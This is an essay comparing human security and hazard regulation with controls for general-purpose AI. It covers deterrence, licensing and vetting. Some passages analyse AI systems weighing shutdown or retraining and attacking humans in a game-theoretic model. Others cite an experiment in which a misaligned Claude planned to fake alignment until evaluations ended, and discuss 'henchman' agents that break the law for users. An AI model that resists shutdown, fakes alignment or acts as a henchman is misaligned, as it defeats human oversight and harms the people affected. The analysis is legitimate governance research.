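# Analogies from human security and hazard regulation for controlling general-purpose AI

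## What is compared, and how to test an analogy

General-purpose AI means an AI system that can do many kinds of tasks, including tasks its developer did not foresee. Examples include the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The same model can draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry. A company can also turn a model into an AI agent by giving it tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and letting it act over many steps with limited human direction. A model's weights are a very large set of numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model, including many instances at once.

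Many proposals for controlling general-purpose AI borrow from controls that societies already apply to other things. A source regime is an existing system of control, such as nuclear licensing or the vetting of staff who handle state secrets, from which someone draws a lesson for AI.

The regimes from which these analogies are drawn fall into two families. The first provides security against trusted people. A missile officer or a bank clerk needs access to do the job, and could use that access to sabotage or steal. Societies respond with criminal law, professional licences, personnel security (the vetting, monitoring and support of people whom an organisation trusts), and two-person rules, which forbid anyone to perform a critical act alone. The second family regulates hazards. It includes the rules for high-containment laboratories and nuclear power stations, liability law for catastrophic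 accidents, the investigation of air crashes, and the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. Both families are relevant to general-purpose AI. An agent with access to a firm's email and source code is in a position somewhat like an employee's, while a file of model weights is closer to a stored pathogen, because its keeper must prevent it from getting out.

The families also differ in what they assume about the cause of harm. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how established industries came to separate safety, which mostly concerns accidents, from security, which mostly concerns adversaries. Accidental faults tend to stay stable once engineers have identified them, so with enough data engineers can estimate fairly well how often they occur. Adversaries adapt, and a fault that users trigger by accident once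 in a million times may work for an attacker every time. The division is not clean in practice, since a laboratory must guard against both a torn glove and a scientist who means to take a sample home, but it explains why a low accident rate is weak evidence of resistance to misuse.

### Harm without a ceiling

Most safety regulation deals with harm that has an upper limit. A driver who loses control of a car may kill the people inside it and some of the people nearby, but the crash does not set off crashes in other cities. Each year's road deaths are the sum of many separate events, which officials can count and insurers can price.

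Unbounded individual harm is harm from one person, device or failure that has no practical upper limit, because it can spread, multiply or destroy at scale. A contagious engineered virus is the clearest example, because the death toll depends on how the virus spreads and hardly at all on how much of it someone releases.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that the two kinds of harm call for different decision rules. In a thin-tailed distribution, no single event accounts for much of the total; no one day could bring 99 per cent of a year's heart attacks. In a fat-tailed distribution, the largest event can outweigh all the others together. Connecting the parts of a system makes its risks more fat-tailed, because shocks that would have averaged out now cascade. Their example is the 2008 financial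 crash, before which two decades of calm data had misled people who relied on them.

Ruin is the extreme case, a loss from which no recovery is possible, as when a gambler loses the whole stake and cannot play on. Taleb and his co-authors argue that repetition makes even small risks of ruin intolerable. Someone who takes a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin ten thousand times has about a 63 per cent chance of being ruined, and with further repetition that figure approaches certainty. They also hold that cost-benefit analysis fails here, because ruin lasts for ever and is therefore an infinite loss, so no finite benefit can offset even a tiny probability of it. On this view, the burden of proof should fall on whoever proposes the risky action, and a lack of evidence of harm should not count in that person's favour, because the evidence would arrive too late.

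The point about repetition follows from basic probability, but the point about infinite cost is weaker. If any non-zero chance of ruin forbids an action, it may also forbid inaction, since a society can perish for lack of a technology it gave up. Taleb and colleagues reduce this problem by confining their principle to harms that can spread through a whole system, and by treating ordinary natural variation as having practically no chance of ending life on earth. The principle's verdicts then depend on which hazards are classed as systemic. They include genetically modified crops because of how the plants spread and how many people eat them. They exclude small-scale nuclear energy because its harms, though potentially large, are local and well studied, so a careful weighing of costs and benefits still makes sense. Nuclear power is a popular model for AI regulation, but on this account its methods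 were developed for a hazard whose possible harm is limited.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, considers what would happen if unbounded harm became easy to cause. Making an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom considers this difficulty a matter of luck. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

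In this world of "easy nukes", the usual controls fail. Secrecy fails because other scientists will make the same discovery. Governments cannot confiscate all the glass, metal and batteries. Punishment deters most people, but not what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the few who would destroy a city whatever the consequences for themselves, out of hatred, delusion, revenge or a wish to see what happens. He finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which would be more than eight thousand people in a population of eight billion.

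From this he hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this condition as one in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing grave crimes, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary as widely as they do now. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

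The more destructive a weapon is, the less easy it has to be to make for it to threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines a weapon that takes five semi-skilled people a year to make. If it is one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities will probably survive. If it is a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he expects civilisation to last only a few years, even though the effort required is the same.

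Bostrom argues that preventive policing would protect such a world if it could intercept anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. His illustration is a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers review anything suspicious. It would cost about 140 US dollars per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Bostrom grants that such a system could shield despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide, and that even a system on standby amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism". He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers overall. He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

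His partial measures are much closer to existing practice. They include background checks and monitoring for staff in some biological laboratories, and having a few closely watched providers offer DNA synthesis as a service instead of selling a machine to every buyer. He thinks such screening helps most in the early years of a technology, when few people can use it.

Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) contrasts the hypothesis with a "Friendly World", where such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear. He thinks many disputes about catastrophic risk come down to which of the two worlds people believe they live in. He also argues that the existence of what he calls "recipes for ruin" depends on circumstances as well as on the laws of physics. For instance, whether a microbe can start a pandemic depends on the immunity of the people exposed to it.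 A society can therefore sometimes make a recipe harmless by changing those circumstances, without monitoring everyone who might use it. Nielsen wants safeguards that keep most of the benefits of liberal institutions, but he admits that he struggles to say how.

### The arithmetic of many units

A little probability theory shows why numbers matter so much. Let there be N units, where a unit may be a cleared employee, a laboratory, a reactor or a running copy of a model, and let each have a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year. One unit gets through the year without catastrophe with probability 1 − p. If the units are independent, all of them do so with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

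1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 0.0001, or one in ten thousand, the results are as follows.

| Units (N) | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year | Median wait for the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | about 6,900 years |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | about 7 years |
| 10,000 | 63% | about 8 months |
| 30,000 | 95% | about 12 weeks |

Every unit in the table is equally trustworthy, and very trustworthy by ordinary standards. A vetting system that produced such people would look excellent in a department of a hundred. To hold the yearly chance at 1 per cent with 30,000 units, p would have to fall to about one in three million, and nobody could confirm a rate that low by watching a few thousand people for a few years.

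In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos extends the same formula over many years to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once many of its members can end it. The median wait is roughly 0.7 divided by the product of N and p. To estimate N, he counted people who published scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, about 180,000 of whom had published five or more. In a later paper, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), he supposed that each of 180,000 people had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a civilisation-ending plague, which gives a median of 3.8 years.

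Publishing on genetics is a poor proxy for the ability to build and spread a plague, and the one in a million is an assumption. Sotos considers the objection that such an attack would need staff, equipment and capital, and with 2,755 capable entities in place of 180,000 people, the median rises to 251 years. If just one of those entities has a 15 per cent yearly chance of acting, the median drops to 4.2 years. This is the best argument for vetting, because when a single outlier carries most of the risk, finding that outlier is worth more than any improvement in the rest.

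The formula is simple because it assumes that units fail independently. Suppose instead that the 30,000 units are copies of one model with one hidden flaw, so that in a given year either all fail or none does. The chance of any failure in a year falls from 95 per cent to 0.01 per cent, but all 30,000 units then fail together, so the average remains three failures per year. Shared flaws therefore lower the calculated risk if a single failure is enough for catastrophe, but make it far higher if society could absorb three failures and not 30,000. Real copies fall somewhere between independent and simultaneous failure, since they run on different inputs. Shared flaws also weaken the evidence from a year without failures, which amounts to 30,000 observations for separate people but perhaps few more than one for copies of one model.

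The value of p does not stay fixed either. One attack can inspire others, as Bostrom expects after the first city is destroyed. An adversary who finds the one-in-a-million fault described by Qi and colleagues will use it at will, which raises p for that unit to nearly one. N can also grow. In one of Sotos's examples, a median of 600 years falls to about 190 if the number of capable actors rises by 1 per cent a year. He notes that machine intelligences would count among those actors if they had the means. The formula is best used to see which quantities matter, since it cannot forecast anything without a defensible p.

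### What an analogy does in policy

An analogy affects policy well before anyone drafts a rule. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects 55 comparisons for AI and sorts them by whether they concern what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an agent, a "stochastic parrot"), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what people use it for (a weapon, a judge) or what side effects it has (a pollutant). Each comparison draws attention to some remedies and away from others. Officials who think of AI as a product will turn to product-safety law, which does not deal with risks that arise during development, while those who think of it as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons will worry about rival states.

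Maas traces this influence through five stages: what inventors try to build, which effects scholars study, which problems reach the political agenda, how policymakers frame them, and how legislators and courts respond. His clearest examples are legal. A 1996 American statute protects online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's maker may enjoy some of that protection if a court likens the chatbot to a search engine, but may be liable for what the chatbot produces if the court regards it as a creator of content. Such effects vary in strength. In a 2011 experiment, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured tougher policing more than people who read about it as a "virus", but a majority of both groups favoured it.

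Among hazard regimes the nuclear one has attracted the most study. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history, strategy or institutions to derive lessons for AI. She searched citation databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, followed up their reference lists, and kept works that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations. They fall into four problem areas:

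- the early development of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed post-war plan for international control of atomic energy;
- international security, including arms races and deterrence;
- international institutions and agreements;
- domestic safety regulation, where authors look to nuclear power and aviation for lessons on oversight, liability and the reporting of incidents.

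The scholars Hatz reviews justify comparing AI to nuclear technology by the scale of possible harm and by the fact that both have peaceful and destructive uses. They also list differences. AI is software, it develops fast, private companies lead the work, inspectors would find it hard to verify what a developer has built, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz's main finding is that the comparison is still useful despite these differences. Nuclear history supplies a vocabulary for strategic problems, precedents for radical proposals, and warnings. Scholars can also learn from working out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

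This is a good defence of studying nuclear history but a weaker one of copying it. If a precedent is useful because of how it differs from AI, it gives no support for copying its institutions. The selection is also biased towards works that find the nuclear case useful, since scholars who saw nothing to learn from it would seldom have written a work that met the criteria. Several of the 43 works warn that history happened only once, so nobody can say what another policy would have achieved.

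Critics go further and argue that analogies mislead. Any technology can be compared to several things, and the comparison that prevails may do so more because it is familiar than because it fits. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) draws a different policy from each of three comparisons: strong safety controls from nuclear technology, retraining and competition policy from the Industrial Revolution, and attention to privacy and market concentration from earlier waves of computing. A comparison can also carry over an unchecked assumption. Maas gives the example of publishing AI research that others could misuse. People who favoured openness pointed to computer security, where disclosing a flaw has traditionally helped defenders because they can repair it. But the weaknesses that AI exploits may lie in human institutions, which nobody can fix quickly. A poor comparison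 is also hard to remove once it is written into a statute.

The objection holds against analogies that rest on overall resemblance. It is weaker against a narrower method, which is to identify what makes a control work in its original setting and then check whether AI has that feature. Maas similarly recommends asking what a metaphor highlights, what it hides, and what other metaphor could have been used.

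### Six questions for the comparison

Controls on dangerous people and dangerous things depend mainly on six features. If one of these features does not carry over to general-purpose AI, an analogy with one regime can fail while an analogy with another still holds.

*How many units are there, and how much harm can one do?* Sotos estimates that about two people, the leaders of the United States and Russia, could end civilisation with nuclear weapons. A control that works for two people may be useless for 180,000. AI systems are hard even to count, because one model may run as thousands of copies, and once somebody publishes or steals the weights, the developer no longer knows how many copies are running.

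*Does the unit respond to threats and rewards?* Criminal penalties, licences and liability assume that their targets have something to lose. This is true of companies and most of their customers, but not of Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. A model owns no property and has no career, so a rule that works on its developer may not affect the model's own behaviour.

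*Do units fail independently?* A second guard adds security only if whatever corrupts the first is unlikely to corrupt the second. Engineers call it common-cause failure when several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness. Copies of one model share nearly everything, so a weakness in one is likely to be in the others.

*Can anyone measure the danger before granting access?* An examining board tests surgeons against a known list of tasks, and a regulator reviews reactor designs against a known list of faults. General-purpose AI can by definition do things its developer did not foresee, so any such list for it is incomplete. The measurement must also remain valid when people search for whatever the test missed.

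*Is there a scarce material or place to guard?* Real nuclear weapons require scarce material, unlike the easy ones Bostrom imagines. Some scholars in Hatz's review liken advanced computer chips to uranium, since chips are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and a trained model can be moved as a file. This is one reason researchers dispute whether AI controls can be modelled on nuclear non-proliferation at all.

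*Can anyone stop or repair the harm once it starts?* A car crash is over in seconds, and a court can order compensation. Nobody can recall a contagious virus, or a set of model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A control has to work the first time unless the harm can be repaired, in which case a society can learn from each failure and tighten the rules.

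## Laws and licences for people

An adult human is also a general-purpose agent. Anyone who can drive, cook and use a computer could also run down a pedestrian, poison a guest or empty a pensioner's bank account. No authority checks people for these abilities before allowing them to live freely. Most people obey most laws out of habit or conviction, and societies rely on punishment for the rest. The threat of punishment deters some offences, and imprisonment physically prevents offenders from committing others, such as burglary, while they are held. States also require licences for work in which incompetence can kill, such as surgery. These licences certify that a person is competent across a whole field.

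### When a threat deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in 1968. In its simplest form, a would-be offender compares the gain from an offence, G, with the severity of the punishment, S, multiplied by the probability p of suffering it. The threat deters the offence when

p × S > G

If a fraud brings in 10,000 dollars and courts convict one fraudster in ten, a deterrent penalty has to be worse than losing 100,000 dollars. A harsher penalty can make up for a lower chance of conviction, and vice versa, so a state that catches half as many offenders can in theory maintain deterrence by doubling the sentence.

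The harm to victims does not appear in the condition, so a modest penalty can deter even a catastrophic act if the offender has little to gain from it. Other features of catastrophic crimes make the condition hard to meet. No state can do much worse to a person than execute them or imprison them for life, so S has a ceiling, and once S reaches it, a heavier penalty can no longer make up for a low chance of capture. The ceiling also removes marginal deterrence, the extra discouragement that comes from attaching a heavier penalty to a worse crime. The economist George Stigler observed that the death penalty leaves no room for it: a murderer who already faces execution risks no further punishment by killing again. The chance of punishment may also fall as the crime gets larger, because police and courts have to survive an attack to punish it. S is close to zero for someone who intends to die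 in the attack.

A country can tolerate such failures in ordinary law enforcement, because a few murders do not endanger it. If a single offender can kill millions, safety depends on Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the few people whom threats of punishment do not deter. Prison comes too late, because the state imprisons people for crimes they have already committed. These limits apply directly to people who misuse AI. A model that helps a suicidal attacker build a weapon increases the harm he can do without making him any easier to deter.

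### Threats against something with copies

Punishment works on people partly because the same person hears the threat, commits the act and suffers the penalty. A developer can run a model as thousands of copies, delete one of them, and restore another from a backup made before the offence. Deleting the copy that broke the law does not penalise the others, and a fine has no effect on a system that owns no property. Developers do penalise unwanted outputs during training, but this changes the model's weights directly, which resembles altering an offender's character more than threatening them with punishment.

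If a threat can influence an AI system, it presumably does so through the system's goals. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model a capable AI system as an agent that acts to advance its goals, and make no claim about whether it is conscious. They suggest that copies with identical goals, if they can coordinate, are best described as a single decision-maker. Losing one copy would be trivial to such a group, and a penalty would be severe only if it endangered the shared goal, such as shutting down every copy or retraining the model.

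The owner may do that anyway, however. Suppose that shutdown would cost the system D, and that the system expects shutdown with probability b even if it behaves well. If misconduct raises the probability to p, the threat adds only

(p − b) × D

If b is 0.9, guaranteed shutdown for misconduct has a tenth of its nominal deterrent effect, and if b is 1 it has none. Salib and Goldstein argue that a misaligned system, one with goals its developer did not intend, is close to this limit. Current law treats it as property that its owner may delete or retrain at will. A company also has a commercial reason to do so, because a system that shares 40 per cent of the company's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80 per cent. Stigler's point about the death penalty therefore applies to the system from the day it starts running.

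### Building agents to obey the law

One way around the problem is to design AI agents to obey the law, so that their obedience doesn't depend on fear of punishment. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should refuse to break the law for the people they serve, at least in high-stakes settings. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and treat the law as an obstacle. A henchman in effect applies Becker's condition on its user's behalf, avoiding wrongs that are easy to detect and trace and committing those that its user will probably get away with.

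O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to treat AI agents as "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. Existing law already separates the two. A comatose patient has rights but can hardly owe duties, so a legislature could create an entity with duties but no rights. O'Keefe and colleagues answer the objection that an AI agent is merely a tool by comparing it to a knife. We blame the stabber for a stabbing, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

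Earlier legal scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few fixed rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is out of date because language models can read statutes and reason about them directly. They give priority to the central parts of constitutional and criminal law and to basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), and do not ask for perfect obedience to every law. They leave open how much legal risk an agent may take.

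O'Keefe and colleagues' case for law-following AI is strongest for government work. Officials can refuse unlawful orders, and a government staffed by AI henchmen, which would obey such orders, would lose that check. Lawsuits are a weak substitute, since immunity rules often protect officials and the state. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require anyone deploying an agent in such a role to show beforehand that it follows the law. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want the test to include cases in which someone tells the agent to break the law. For many other settings, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest fines and tort liability for people who build or use henchmen.

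Developers have taken small steps in this direction. Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, both tell the models to avoid illegal activity. O'Keefe and colleagues say it is unclear how well the models comply.

The strongest objection is that the proposal presupposes much of what it is meant to provide. If developers could reliably give a model a motive to obey the law, they could probably also give it a motive to harm nobody, and misalignment would be a much smaller problem. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the motive to obey the law may be hard to instil. It may also be hard to verify. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic deliberately produced a misaligned version of Claude, which reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned until it had passed its evaluations. Because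 the misalignment was deliberate, the experiment shows that such concealment is possible but not how common it is. A test of lawfulness before deployment would still have to rule it out. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, distinguishes "legal foundations" from "technical constraints" in its subtitle. A duty can make sense in law even if no engineer knows how to guarantee compliance.

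Commenters on *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier online version of the idea, raised a different doubt. An AI system that follows human preferences will obey an obviously good law anyway, so the law adds little. The best reply is that law is more legitimate, because elected legislatures make it in public, whereas a company chooses a model's values for itself. This is a good reason to prefer law as the standard, but it doesn't make training more reliable. Since copies of a model share its weaknesses, a prompt that turns one agent into a henchman will probably work on the rest.

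### Giving AI systems something to lose

If threats fail because an AI system already expects the worst, it needs something it would want to keep. Salib and Goldstein use game theory to work out what that could be.

Their model has two players, humans and AIs, each of which can attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. For AIs, it means permanently stopping humans from pursuing their own goals. In each cell of the table, the AIs' payoff comes first.

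| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring. If humans ignore them, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and by symmetry for humans as well. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both than if they had cooperated.

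The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order assumes that an attacker can seize resources, that fighting destroys some of them, that striking first beats defending, and that mutual attack destroys the most. The model covers only systems of "moderate power". Humans can switch off weaker systems and pose no threat to overwhelmingly strong ones, which may also need nothing from humans.

An obvious remedy is a right not to be deleted. In one version, humans keep exploiting AI labour but treat the AIs well enough to change the lower-left payoffs to 1,500 for the AIs and 3,500 for humans. The AIs then do better by obeying than by fighting, and humans do better by exploiting the AIs than by ignoring them. But the arrangement is fragile. If a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right produces peace, because humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the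 AIs obedient and would end up with less than the 3,000 they would get by ignoring them. The AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise, since every improvement in their treatment leaves humans with less.

In *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) favour giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injury, all of which corporations already have. They leave out political rights, which they consider probably unnecessary for safety. A contract not to fight would be useless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Small contracts are enforceable. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. In the paper's model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, more than a successful attack would bring. Peace then becomes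 an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by departing from it alone. Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack still does better to strike.

With rights in place, penalties would be effective again. A court could fine an AI system or bar it from some kinds of business, as it might a dishonest lawyer, and could match the penalty to the offence. In the terms used above, good behaviour would lower b.

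The calculation leaves out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would in general just require more trades. This is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth d times the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only when d is above 0.9994. A system that sees a 0.1 per cent chance of being replaced before each new trade would value the series at 3,000, so it would do better to attack. Larger trades would allow a larger discount. Even so, the argument applies only to AI systems that expect to keep their position for a long time, and developers replace their models often.

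Trade also requires that humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, using the example of a lawyer who bills 1,000 dollars an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant 300 dollars to do it, because half an hour of her own time is worth 500. Humans might likewise keep doing jobs that AI systems could do better. Salib and Goldstein concede that AI systems, unlike the lawyer, can copy themselves, and that humans' comparative advantage may run out.

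The strongest objection is that the rights could make AI systems more dangerous. A system that earns money can buy computing power, weapons or political influence, and may become strong enough to need no partner. To address this, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons, and would set penalties by how far a violation moved the system towards becoming ungovernable. But those penalties depend on humans being able to enforce them, and a system that grew more powerful would erode that ability.

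They also argue that rights are worth the risk because conflict is "practically assured" without them, so at worst rights postpone it. They grant that a postponed conflict could be more destructive. The argument depends on the first table being accurate, and they acknowledge that relations between humans and AI systems might instead resemble an assurance game, in which each side prefers peace as long as it expects peace. Peace might then hold without rights, and the extra power that rights confer would be a drawback with no benefit. The evidence from human affairs is encouraging but only distantly relevant. For example, Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, but neither community could copy itself or expected soon to surpass the other in every skill.

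### Holding people and firms responsible

Many lawyers think both proposals are unnecessary, because the law can already deter the people and firms behind an AI system. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who argues that criticism of an algorithm is really criticism of its programming, its data and the people who use it. He compares the algorithm to the golem of Jewish legend, whose misdeeds are the responsibility of the rabbi who made it. Other scholars would extend *respondeat superior*, the rule that makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, to the developers and users of AI agents.

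Companies own property and have managers who fear prison, so this approach meets Becker's condition without any theory of what AI systems want. It also gives a company no excuse to blame its product. But it needs some standard for the AI agent's own conduct, because an employer is liable under *respondeat superior* only if the employee has committed a tort. A court would have to decide what counts as a tort when software acts. This is one reason O'Keefe and colleagues see their proposal as a complement to liability for people.

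The most serious objection is that a developer may fear a lawsuit and still not know how to make its model safe. It could withhold the model, but a company that profits from a release while outsiders bear most of the risk will release too readily, and it cannot pay more in damages than it owns. Salib and Goldstein add that rules designed to hold humans accountable will fail once AI systems can act without human oversight. For example, an agent running on stolen weights might have no employer to sue.

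### Licensing a machine as a doctor

Licensing works before anyone has suffered harm. In the United States, a state board licenses doctors after they complete medical school, pass national examinations and treat patients under supervision as residents. Other practitioners, such as nurse practitioners, may give only the treatments within their scope of practice, which state law defines. Boards can restrict, suspend or revoke a licence, which removes dangerous practitioners and gives others a reason to take care.

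Licensing is attractive for general-purpose AI because a licence does not list every act in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews clinical AI as "software as a medical device", and has cleared more than 1,000 tools, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks. But a language model can discuss any symptom a patient brings up. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) therefore ask, in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, whether regulators should license such systems much as they license clinicians.

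*FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, from CHLPI, a health-law centre at Harvard, describes how licensing would work. The developer would obtain a licence for the base model, and the licensing authority would define the model's scope of practice. The model would have to reach minimum scores in each permitted area, complete a period of supervised practice in an accredited clinic, and then be retested regularly. According to *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the authority could demand corrections to a model, suspend or revoke its licence, and list disciplined models in a public database. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for high-risk functions or while the licence was restricted. Liability would shift to the developer as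 the system gained autonomy, for instance in lower-risk functions.

Each step of licensing changes when the practitioner is software. Doctors with the same licence differ in skill, whereas copies of one model are nearly identical, so supervised practice in one clinic is evidence about all of them. But a developer can update a model overnight, and the authority would then have to decide whether the new version is still the practitioner it examined. Officials may also hesitate to revoke a widely used model's licence, because that would remove it from every clinic on the same day, whereas striking off one surgeon leaves the rest of the hospital running. The threat of revocation acts on the developer, which would lose its market, and not on the model, which would simply be recalled.

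Legislators have begun to consider parts of the idea. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the US Congress, would let AI systems prescribe drugs without human sign-off. Bressman and colleagues think that independent practice "may still be a stretch". The Cicero Institute, a think tank, has drafted a model bill, which state legislatures may adopt but which has no legal force of its own. Its *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (January 2026) would create a new type of licensed healthcare provider for AI services and require insurance equivalent to a doctor's malpractice cover, a bond, and the patient's informed consent. The August 2026 version, the *AI Clinical Services Act*, keeps the same structure and gives a financial reason for it: without a licence, AI services cannot be reimbursed, so their makers must charge patients directly or sell to existing providers.

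Another model bill, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, comes from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates draft laws among state legislators. It defines a clinical AI service as software that does work on a particular patient that would count as practising medicine if a licensed clinician did it, whether the software only advises or acts alone. Because the definition depends on what the software does, it is hard to avoid by calling the product an assistant. It could also cover a general chatbot that people reasonably use for medical questions, even if its maker never sold it as a doctor.

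The *JAMA Internal Medicine* editorial *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* calls the proposal by Bressman and colleagues "a clever thought experiment". It points out that someone would have to decide who is responsible for a licensed model, and that regulators would need enough expertise to judge one. Medical boards consist largely of doctors, who know from their own training what a competent colleague looks like but have no such experience with software.

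### What an examination shows

A licensing exam tests a sample of a candidate's knowledge, and examiners infer from the score what else the candidate can do. This is reasonable for people, because a candidate who answers questions about drug doses correctly has usually spent years around patients and learned skills the exam doesn't test, such as noticing when a patient stops breathing. An AI model can get the same score without that experience, so its score is weaker evidence that it has those other skills.

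O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, did better than most human candidates on the bar examination that American lawyers must pass. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, it applied rules to facts correctly 82.2 per cent of the time, but the same analysis found that language models recalled the rules themselves correctly only 59.2 per cent of the time. In 2023 a New York court fined a lawyer 5,000 dollars for submitting a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. Later models are much better, so these percentages are out of date, but they show that a model can do well in an examination without having all the skills that such a result normally implies. AI tools do make lawyers significantly more productive, so a system with a high score can be useful when a professional checks its work. The score is weaker evidence about how well a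 system would work alone.

Most of the evidence for a clinical licence would thus have to come from supervised practice, and the strength of that evidence depends on the number of cases. If a model completes 10,000 supervised consultations without a serious error, then by a standard statistical rule we can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that upper limit, a doctor who sees 3,000 patients a year would make roughly one serious error annually, and a model that handles a million consultations would make 300. Health authorities might accept this if human doctors did worse. They could not accept a similar limit on the chance that a model helps someone make a contagious virus, and no realistic period of supervision could show that the chance was low enough.

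## Personnel security and insider risk

A medical licence shows that a doctor can do the work, but not that she will keep her patients' records private when somebody offers to buy them. Organisations that hold secrets, weapons or large sums of money need assurance that their staff are loyal as well as skilled, and they seek it through personnel security.

Personnel security guards against insiders, the people or systems with legitimate access who use it, deliberately or not, in a harmful way. *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (2025) is by Paul Martin, who used to run the British government's centre for protecting national infrastructure, and Sarah Mercer, who researches AI at the Alan Turing Institute in London. They point out that insiders understand the organisation and its defences, are trusted by their colleagues, and often have authority over some of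 them. The most dangerous insiders work for a capable outsider, such as a hostile state or a criminal group. Martin and Mercer sort the defences into pre-trust measures, which an organisation applies before it grants access; in-trust measures, which continue while the person has access; and foundations, such as governance and workplace culture, on which the rest depends.

### From application to continuous vetting

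The United States runs one of the largest vetting systems in the world. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, in *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide for applicants from the research organisation RAND, divide it into six steps:

1. An agency makes a conditional job offer and, if the post requires it, sponsors the candidate for a security clearance.
2. The candidate completes a detailed questionnaire and may have to give fingerprints.
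3. The agency checks identity, credit and police records, and may let the candidate start work provisionally.
4. An investigator verifies the answers, searches further records and, for more sensitive posts, interviews the candidate and people who know them.
5. An adjudicator, a trained official, weighs the file against national guidelines. Some agencies also require a polygraph test or a psychological examination.
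6. The successful candidate enters continuous vetting.

The first five steps are pre-trust measures. Even a person who passes them all may see a particular secret only if their job requires it. This "need to know" rule limits what one traitor can take, regardless of how good the vetting was.

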